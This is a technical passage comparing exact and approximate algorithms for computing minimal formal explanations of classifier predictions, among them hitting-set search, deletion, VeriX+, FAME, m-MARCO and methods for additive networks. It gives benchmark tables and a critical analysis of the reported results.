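With u = 1 and w = 0, the formula holds whenever v is at least −1 or at most 1, which covers every number. The values matter here too, since with u = −1 and w = 0 the formula fails for v = 0. An explanation search would have to use the input's own values.

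Branch and bound was faster on 373 of the program-analysis formulas. Mistral averaged 0.33 seconds, while Mint+, a version of Mint that begins with one-variable checks, averaged 1.23 seconds. Part of the difference is probably start-up time, since Ignatiev and Previti describe their program in *Mint* as a Python prototype, whereas Mistral is written in C++.

Ignatiev and colleagues considered these formulas too easy and made harder ones. They joined each formula by "or" to a second formula that can never be true but is hard to refute. The second formula has its own variables, so it does not change the minimum satisfying assignment. They used two families of such formulas, one based on the pigeonhole principle (n pigeons do not fit into n − 1 holes) and one on the fact that a finite ordering must have a maximal element. Each run had a limit of one hour:

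| Added formula | Mint+, solved of 373 | Mint+, average seconds | Mistral, solved of 373 | Mistral, average seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pigeonhole, size 5 | 373 | 4.74 | 373 | 149.4 |
| Pigeonhole, size 6 | 373 | 15.3 | 195 | over 2,784 |
| Pigeonhole, size 7 | 371 | over 84 | 9 | over 3,513 |
| Ordering, size 5 | 373 | 6.9 | 373 | 421.9 |
| Ordering, size 6 | 373 | 24.0 | 18 | over 3,431 |
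| Ordering, size 7 | 371 | over 165 | 9 | over 3,474 |

This gap is much larger than the one in the 2021 table, and in the opposite direction. However, the test suits hitting sets, because it adds as many as 84 variables that are irrelevant to the answer. Branch and bound has to check and free these one at a time, while hitting-set search proposes a variable only if it needs one to hit a set on its list. The two programs also used different solvers for their checks, so the search method may account for only part of the difference.

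Irrelevant features are common in images, where a classifier may ignore most of the background, but they are much less common in a ten-word review. This difference may be why the two comparisons disagree. If so, hitting-set search should have the advantage on inputs with many features and short explanations, as in the k-of-n model, provided that the verifier can finish the final proof.

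## How it compares with deletion, enumeration and methods that use the model's structure

The simplest alternative to hitting-set search is deletion. It starts with every feature fixed and tries freeing them one at a time, leaving a feature free only if the verifier proves that those still fixed are sufficient. This takes n checks for an input with n features, and the result is subset-minimal.

Deletion needs only one pass because it never fixes a feature again after freeing it. Suppose a is the only free feature, and freeing b as well would allow a counterexample. Freeing b would still allow that counterexample after deletion has freed c or d, so b does not need a second test.

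In the four-feature model, trying to delete the features in the order a, b, c, d leaves {b, c, d}, and the reverse order leaves {a, b}. Each run takes four checks, and neither shows which result is the minimum.

On images, the order in which deletion tries the pixels also determines where the explanation lies. In 2018, Ignatiev and colleagues trained small networks to tell two handwritten digits apart, such as 1 and 3, and ran deletion from the top left pixel to the bottom right. It freed the top of the image and kept the bottom. This explanation is correct but does little to show a reader why the image is a 1. They suggest starting with the pixels far from the centre, or with the dark ones.

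### What exact search saved in 2018

The same experiments compared deletion with hitting-set search on 12 tabular data sets. With the MILP solver, deletion finished all 12 within the half-hour limit, and hitting-set search finished these nine:

| Data set (features) | Deletion, average size | Minimum, average size | Deletion, seconds each | Hitting sets, seconds each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
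| Breast cancer (9) | 5.15 | 4.86 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Cleve (13) | 8.62 | 7.89 | 0.32 | 5.14 |
| Cleveland (13) | 9.23 | 8.92 | 0.34 | 2.03 |
| Glass (9) | 7.82 | 7.68 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Glass2 (9) | 5.20 | 4.51 | 0.15 | 0.74 |
| Heart-statlog (13) | 8.13 | 7.09 | 0.15 | 1.01 |
| Hepatitis (19) | 11.42 | 9.39 | 0.06 | 2.89 |
| Voting (16) | 4.56 | 3.46 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Spect (22) | 7.31 | 6.44 | 0.07 | 0.67 |

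The exact search used 0.14 to 2.03 fewer features per explanation and took about 2 to 48 times as long. The reduction and the slowdown were both largest on Hepatitis.

The paper's overall averages exaggerate the difference in size between subset-minimal and minimum explanations. Subset-minimal explanations kept an average of 60.5% of the features across all 12 data sets, while minimum explanations kept 52.6% across only nine. On those nine, the subset-minimal explanations found by deletion kept 58.2%, so the difference is 5.6 percentage points instead of 7.9.

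The saving is unknown for the three data sets on which exact search did not finish, which have 14, 25 and 32 features. The nine in the table are those where exact search was easy, so deletion may do better or worse elsewhere. Exact search also never finished on the digit images, where deletion took 53 seconds on average and kept about 500 of the 784 pixels. Solvers and verifiers have improved a lot since then, so these times are now only of historical interest.

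### Freeing many features with one check

Deletion is slow on images because it makes one check per pixel, and each check depends on the results of the earlier ones. VeriX+, which Wu and colleagues published in 2024, makes fewer checks by testing blocks of features. Boumazouza and colleagues describe one version as a binary search for runs of consecutive features that can all be free.

Suppose a model has 16 features and only the 11th matters. The search first tries to free all 16, which fails. Freeing features 1 to 8 passes, 1 to 12 fails, 1 to 10 passes and 1 to 11 fails, so the search keeps feature 11. A sixth check frees features 12 to 16 together. Deletion would need 16 checks to reach the same explanation.

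The saving depends on how much of the input can be left free. Each kept feature can take several checks to locate, so if nearly every feature has to stay, this search needs more checks than deletion.

A second version of VeriX+ uses QuickXplain, an older divide-and-conquer algorithm that examines both halves of a block. Boumazouza and colleagues note that it can find smaller explanations but takes longer. Both versions produce explanations that are only subset-minimal.

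Their own method, *FAME*, doesn't guarantee subset-minimality either, unless an exact verifier completes the search. It computes a linear bound on how far any rival label could get ahead of the original one, with each free pixel contributing separately. Suppose the rival is at least 10 points behind when every pixel is fixed, and four pixels could contribute up to 2, 3, 4 and 6 points. Freeing the first three adds at most 9 points, so all three can be free. Freeing all four could add 15, so the bound can't rule out a change of label.

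With one rival label, taking the smallest contributions first frees as many pixels as the bound permits. With several rivals, a pixel may contribute little for one and a lot for another, and finding the best selection is NP-hard, so *FAME* uses a greedy rule. In a single round, this rule kept six to nine more pixels on average than an exact solver and was about 9 to 13 times faster.

The bounds are loose when every pixel can vary at once. *FAME* therefore computes them for cases where only a limited number of additional pixels may change, frees a batch within that limit, and computes tighter bounds for the next batch. Here are the averages for four networks:

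| Network | VeriX+, pixels kept | VeriX+, seconds | *FAME*, pixels kept | *FAME*, seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits, fully connected | 280.2 | 13.9 | 225.1 | 8.8 |
| Digits, convolutional | 159.8 | 56.7 | 122.1 | 5.6 |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313.4 | 56.2 | 332.7 | 5.3 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338.3 | 185.0 | 322.4 | 7.4 |

On three of the four networks, explanations that might still contain unnecessary pixels were smaller than subset-minimal ones, from which no pixel could be removed. Subset-minimality is therefore a weak guide to size. Running VeriX+ on the output of *FAME* removed about nine more pixels on the convolutional digit network and less than one on the others. These figures do not show how far the explanations are from the minimum size, because neither method produces a lower bound.

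### A map of the subsets already explored

Another way to find a minimum explanation is to list all the subset-minimal ones and take the smallest. According to *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024), most work on listing explanations uses the MARCO algorithm. MARCO keeps a "map", a logical formula with one yes/no variable per feature. Each solution of the formula is a set of features to free that the algorithm has not yet dealt with.

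In each round, a logic solver draws such a set, called a *seed*, and the verifier checks whether all its features can be free at once. If they can, MARCO adds features until no more can be free. The features outside this enlarged set are a subset-minimal explanation, and the map excludes the enlarged set and all its subsets. If they can't, MARCO removes features from the seed until it reaches a minimal disagreement set, and the map excludes every set that contains it. When the map has no solutions left, MARCO has found every subset-minimal explanation and every minimal disagreement set.

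The complete list of subset-minimal explanations can be very long. In *Finding Minimum-Cost Explanations for Predictions made by Tree Ensembles*, Törnblom, Karlsson and Nadjm-Tehrani (2025) found several predictions that each had more than 500,000. Only a small share were minimum, and these were much shorter than the rest.

Their algorithm, m-MARCO, avoids most of this list. Once it has an explanation, it adds a rule to the map that excludes every seed with too few free features to lead to a cheaper one. In the four-feature model with equal costs, a run can look like this:

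| Seed to free | Check | Enlarged or reduced to | What the map now excludes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| b | passes | {b, d}, which leaves the explanation {a, c} | every set with fewer than three free features |
| a, b, c | fails | {b, c} | every set that frees both b and c |
| a, b, d | fails | {a, d} | every set that frees both a and d |

Every set of three or more features contains {b, c} or {a, d}, so the map has no solutions left and {a, c} is a minimum explanation. Full enumeration would take seven rounds, one for each of the three explanations and each of the four minimal disagreement sets.

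Enlarging and reducing the seeds takes further checks. This run makes 12 checks in total, three of them repeats, while hitting-set search took between three and ten on the same model. The extra checks matter less if each one is very quick, as in the method Törnblom and colleagues use for tree ensembles.

Their verifier works out the range of outputs each tree can produce and adds the ranges up. In one example, a classifier with three trees labels an Android app as malware when the trees' total is above zero. Suppose the permissions to install packages and to read contacts are free, and the app requests all the others. The trees' ranges are then −0.19 to 0.34, −0.14 to 0.29 and −0.17 to 0.11. The total could be positive or negative, so the verifier splits on the first tree.

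If the app can install packages, the first tree gives 0.34, the total is at least 0.03, and the label is always "malware". If it cannot, the first tree gives −0.19 and the total's sign is still uncertain, so the verifier splits on the second tree. If the app can read contacts, the total is then about −0.5, which is a counterexample. Törnblom and colleagues report that this verifier made computing subset-minimal explanations about 2,500 times faster than with earlier tools.

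On 21 ensembles of 50 trees, with 7 to 60 features, m-MARCO was 2.7 times as fast overall as an algorithm based on minimum hitting sets and 27 times as fast as full enumeration. It was also faster than branch and bound, the method from the previous section. These results are for trees, where the time spent outside the verifier is likely to be a large part of the total. With a neural network whose checks take minutes, m-MARCO's additional checks could easily cancel a 2.7-fold speedup.

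### Sorting the features of an additive network

All the methods so far treat the model as something to query. For some models, the structure makes the exact minimum easy to find. The additive networks from the first section, which have one small network per feature, are an example:

F(x) = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

The model predicts one label when the score F(x) is at least zero and the other when it is negative. Since no term of F depends on more than one feature, each feature has a fixed *worst-case loss*, the most that changing it can move the score towards the other label. A set of features can be free together exactly when their losses add up to no more than the score can move in that direction without changing the label.

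The four-feature model is also additive. Its losses are 3 for a, 2 each for b and c, and 1 for d, and it can lose up to 3 points without changing the prediction. Choosing the smallest losses first frees d and then either b or c, for a total loss of 3. Three features can't be freed, because that would lose at least 5 points. The features left fixed are {a, c} or {a, b}, which are the two minimum explanations.

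Bassan and colleagues turned this into an algorithm for neural networks in February 2026. Because a small network's exact worst-case loss is hard to compute, they place each loss between a lower and an upper bound and use the verifier to halve the interval repeatedly, until no two intervals overlap and the order is certain. Each check involves only one feature, and the checks can run in parallel.

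The algorithm then uses binary search to find how far down the sorted list it can go. This takes a logarithmic number of checks on the whole model, about five for 30 features. Including the preparation, the number of checks grows roughly linearly with the number of features for a fixed precision. If two losses were equal, such as those of b and c, the algorithm could never separate them, but either order would give an explanation of the same size.

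Sorting works because every feature counts equally toward the size of an explanation. If a counts as 5 instead of 1 in the four-feature model, freeing the features with the smallest losses first still leaves an explanation that contains a and totals at least 6, although {b, c, d} totals 3. When features count unequally, the task becomes a knapsack problem, in which each feature has a value and uses up part of a limited capacity.

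### When features interact

Purely additive models can't represent combined effects, such as a drug being harmful only at a certain age. In November 2026, Refaeli and colleagues studied networks that also have terms for pairs or larger groups of features. On California house prices, a purely additive network was 86.2% accurate, and one with a term for every pair was 88.9% accurate.

Sorting no longer works on such models because a single feature has no fixed loss. A pair's term might lose nothing when only one of its features is free, but a great deal when both are. Finding the smallest explanation is then as hard in general as for any other neural network, as an earlier section explained.

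Refaeli and colleagues make the problem easier with the stricter test from the first section, which lets each term choose its own values for the free features. They give an example with three yes/no features, in which the score is a term for features 1 and 2 plus a term for features 2 and 3. Only feature 2 is free:

| Value of feature 2 | Term for features 1 and 2 | Term for features 2 and 3 | Total |
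| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (the input) | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |

The total is positive either way, so features 1 and 3 are a sufficient explanation. The stricter test allows 0 in one term and 1 in the other, which gives −4, so the same explanation fails. A set that passes the stricter test is always sufficient, but the smallest such set may be larger than the smallest sufficient set.

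With this test, the losses of the terms add up, and an integer program can choose the features. Refaeli and colleagues solve it twice, once with lower bounds on the losses and once with upper bounds. The lower bounds give a feature set no larger than the optimum, and the upper bounds give one no smaller. If the two sets have the same size, the second is optimal. Otherwise the verifier tightens the bounds and the program runs again.

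The results are true minima when the features fall into small separate groups and interact only within them. The method can then treat each group as one term, and no two terms share a feature. It slows down as the groups grow, because the number of losses to compute doubles with each feature added to a group. On a bicycle-hire data set, the average time rose from 243 seconds with pairs to 914 seconds with triples. With interactions among four features, the method finished fewer than a third of the inputs within an hour.

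### Why brute force beat hitting sets

The same paper contains a recent test of hitting-set search against other exact methods. The brute-force method tries every set of features in order of size until one qualifies as an explanation. Hitting-set search and brute force both looked for ordinary minimum explanations, on networks with a term for every feature and every pair of features, where each feature could move by a tenth of a standard deviation. The last two columns are for the integer program, which finds the smallest explanation under the stricter definition.

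| Data set (features) | Hitting sets, solved | Median seconds | Brute force, solved | Median seconds | Integer program, solved | Median seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California Housing (8) | 4,128 of 4,128 | 324.9 | 4,128 of 4,128 | 6.5 | 4,070 of 4,125 | 7.6 |
| Diabetes (8) | 72 of 154 | 3,600.1 | 154 of 154 | 41.0 | 154 of 154 | 29.0 |
| Heart Disease (13) | 8 of 61 | 3,603.1 | 14 of 61 | 2,783.6 | 61 of 61 | 116.8 |
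| German Credit (20) | 23 of 200 | 3,607.2 | 0 of 200 | – | 199 of 200 | 110.3 |

On California Housing, brute force was 50 times as fast as hitting-set search. With eight features there are only 256 sets to try, and most explanations were tiny. If the smallest explanation has one feature, brute force needs at most nine checks, and if it has two, at most 37.

However, this does not explain why hitting-set search was so much slower. The loop in this report also tries small sets before larger ones and never repeats a candidate, so the same limits of nine and 37 apply to it. Choosing a hitting set among eight features should take far less than a second, so most of the running time probably went into producing the disagreement sets, for example by shrinking each one with further verifier calls. The verifier in these experiments mainly computes bounds, which are more useful for proofs than for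 finding counterexamples.

The Diabetes results support the same conclusion. The minimum explanation there averaged 0.62 features, so at least 58 of the 154 inputs have an empty explanation. A search that begins with the empty set can solve each of those with one check. If the 72 solved inputs include all of them, hitting-set search solved at most 14 others. The test is therefore strong evidence against this implementation but weaker evidence against the method. On German Credit, where brute force has about a million sets to try, hitting-set search still solved 23 inputs.

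On California Housing, both exact methods solved every input, but the average explanation size was 1.17 features with hitting-set search and 1.26 with brute force. Two correct exact methods would give the same average, so at least one of these figures is not the true average minimum size. The paper does not explain the difference. One possible cause is how the programs treat a check that returns "unknown".

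The other averages reported for hitting-set search are not averages of minimum explanation sizes. On Diabetes, the reported average is 4.81 features, so 72 explanations would contain about 346 features in total. By the brute-force figures, the minimum explanations of all 154 inputs contain only about 95. The reported average must therefore include runs that hit the time limit. The same is probably true of the averages for Heart Disease (11.77 of 13 features) and German Credit (18.85 of 20).

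The average explanation size for brute force on Heart Disease, 2.07, is misleadingly low. It covers only the 14 patients for whom the search finished, and brute force finishes soonest when the explanation is small.

Deletion did well on the two smallest data sets. On the same California Housing network, deleting features in order of sensitivity gave explanations that averaged 1.28 features, barely more than brute force. On Diabetes, the average was 0.78, compared with 0.62 for brute force.

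In one of the paper's examples, the model predicts that a patient is free of heart disease. The integer program found an explanation with five features, and deletion found one with eight. Refaeli and colleagues conclude that no explanation with four or fewer features exists, but their method proves this only for the stricter kind of explanation, so a shorter ordinary one may exist.

### Guarantees, checks and timeouts

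The methods differ as much in what they leave behind when they run out of time as in how long they take. In this table, n is the number of features:

| Method | Guarantee if it finishes | Number of checks | Result on timeout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deletion | subset-minimal | n | a sufficient explanation, perhaps with spare features |
| VeriX+ | subset-minimal | far fewer than n when large blocks can be free | a sufficient explanation, perhaps with spare features |
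| *FAME* without an exact verifier | sufficient | a few rounds of bounds, then checks of leftover features | a sufficient explanation |
| Brute force by size | minimum, with equal costs | up to 2ⁿ | a lower bound, no explanation except the whole input |
| Hitting-set search | minimum | up to 2ⁿ | a lower bound, no explanation except the whole input |
| Branch and bound | minimum | exponential in the worst case | a sufficient explanation, usually with a weak lower bound |
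| m-MARCO | minimum | exponential in the worst case | the best explanation so far, and disagreement sets that give a lower bound |
| Sorting, additive networks | minimum, with equal costs | about linear, mostly on one-feature networks | a sufficient explanation, if the current upper bounds on the losses are used |
| Integer program, networks with interactions | minimum under the stricter test, true minimum for separate groups | a linear number of rounds, each with many small checks | a sufficient explanation and a lower bound for the notion it minimises |

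When every customer must get an answer within a minute, a method that may return only the whole input is too unreliable. Deletion and its faster versions always have a usable explanation, which can only shrink as they run. For additive networks, the exact method is a better choice than deletion because it needs little more work and is often faster.

### Exact minima as a yardstick

For other models, the main argument against finding an exact minimum is the computation it takes. Ignatiev and colleagues made this argument in 2018, and the California Housing result supports it, since hitting-set search took minutes to shorten explanations by about a tenth of a feature on average.

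They also argued that minima are still worth computing because they provide a standard for judging methods that need less computation. Without the true minimum, the size of deletion's explanations would not show that they were nearly optimal on California Housing, or that they kept about four times as many features as necessary on the additive breast cancer model in the first section.

The model's confidence doesn't reliably predict where deletion will do badly either. Refaeli and colleagues measured the correlation between the score's distance from the decision boundary and the number of features their method saved over deletion. It was 0.79 on a data set about criminal reoffending, but −0.26 on one about home loans, and only 0.16 over all 14,302 inputs. A bank therefore can't reliably pick out the predictions where deletion is likely to do badly and run the exact search only on those.

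This argument justifies computing exact minima only for a sample of inputs. A hospital could explain 50 patients' predictions with both deletion and exact search, then use deletion for the rest if the explanations differ in size by less than one feature on average. The sample should include patients on whom the exact search timed out, with its lower bounds in place of the missing minima. Otherwise the comparison covers only easy inputs, like the 14 heart patients for whom brute force found the minimum.
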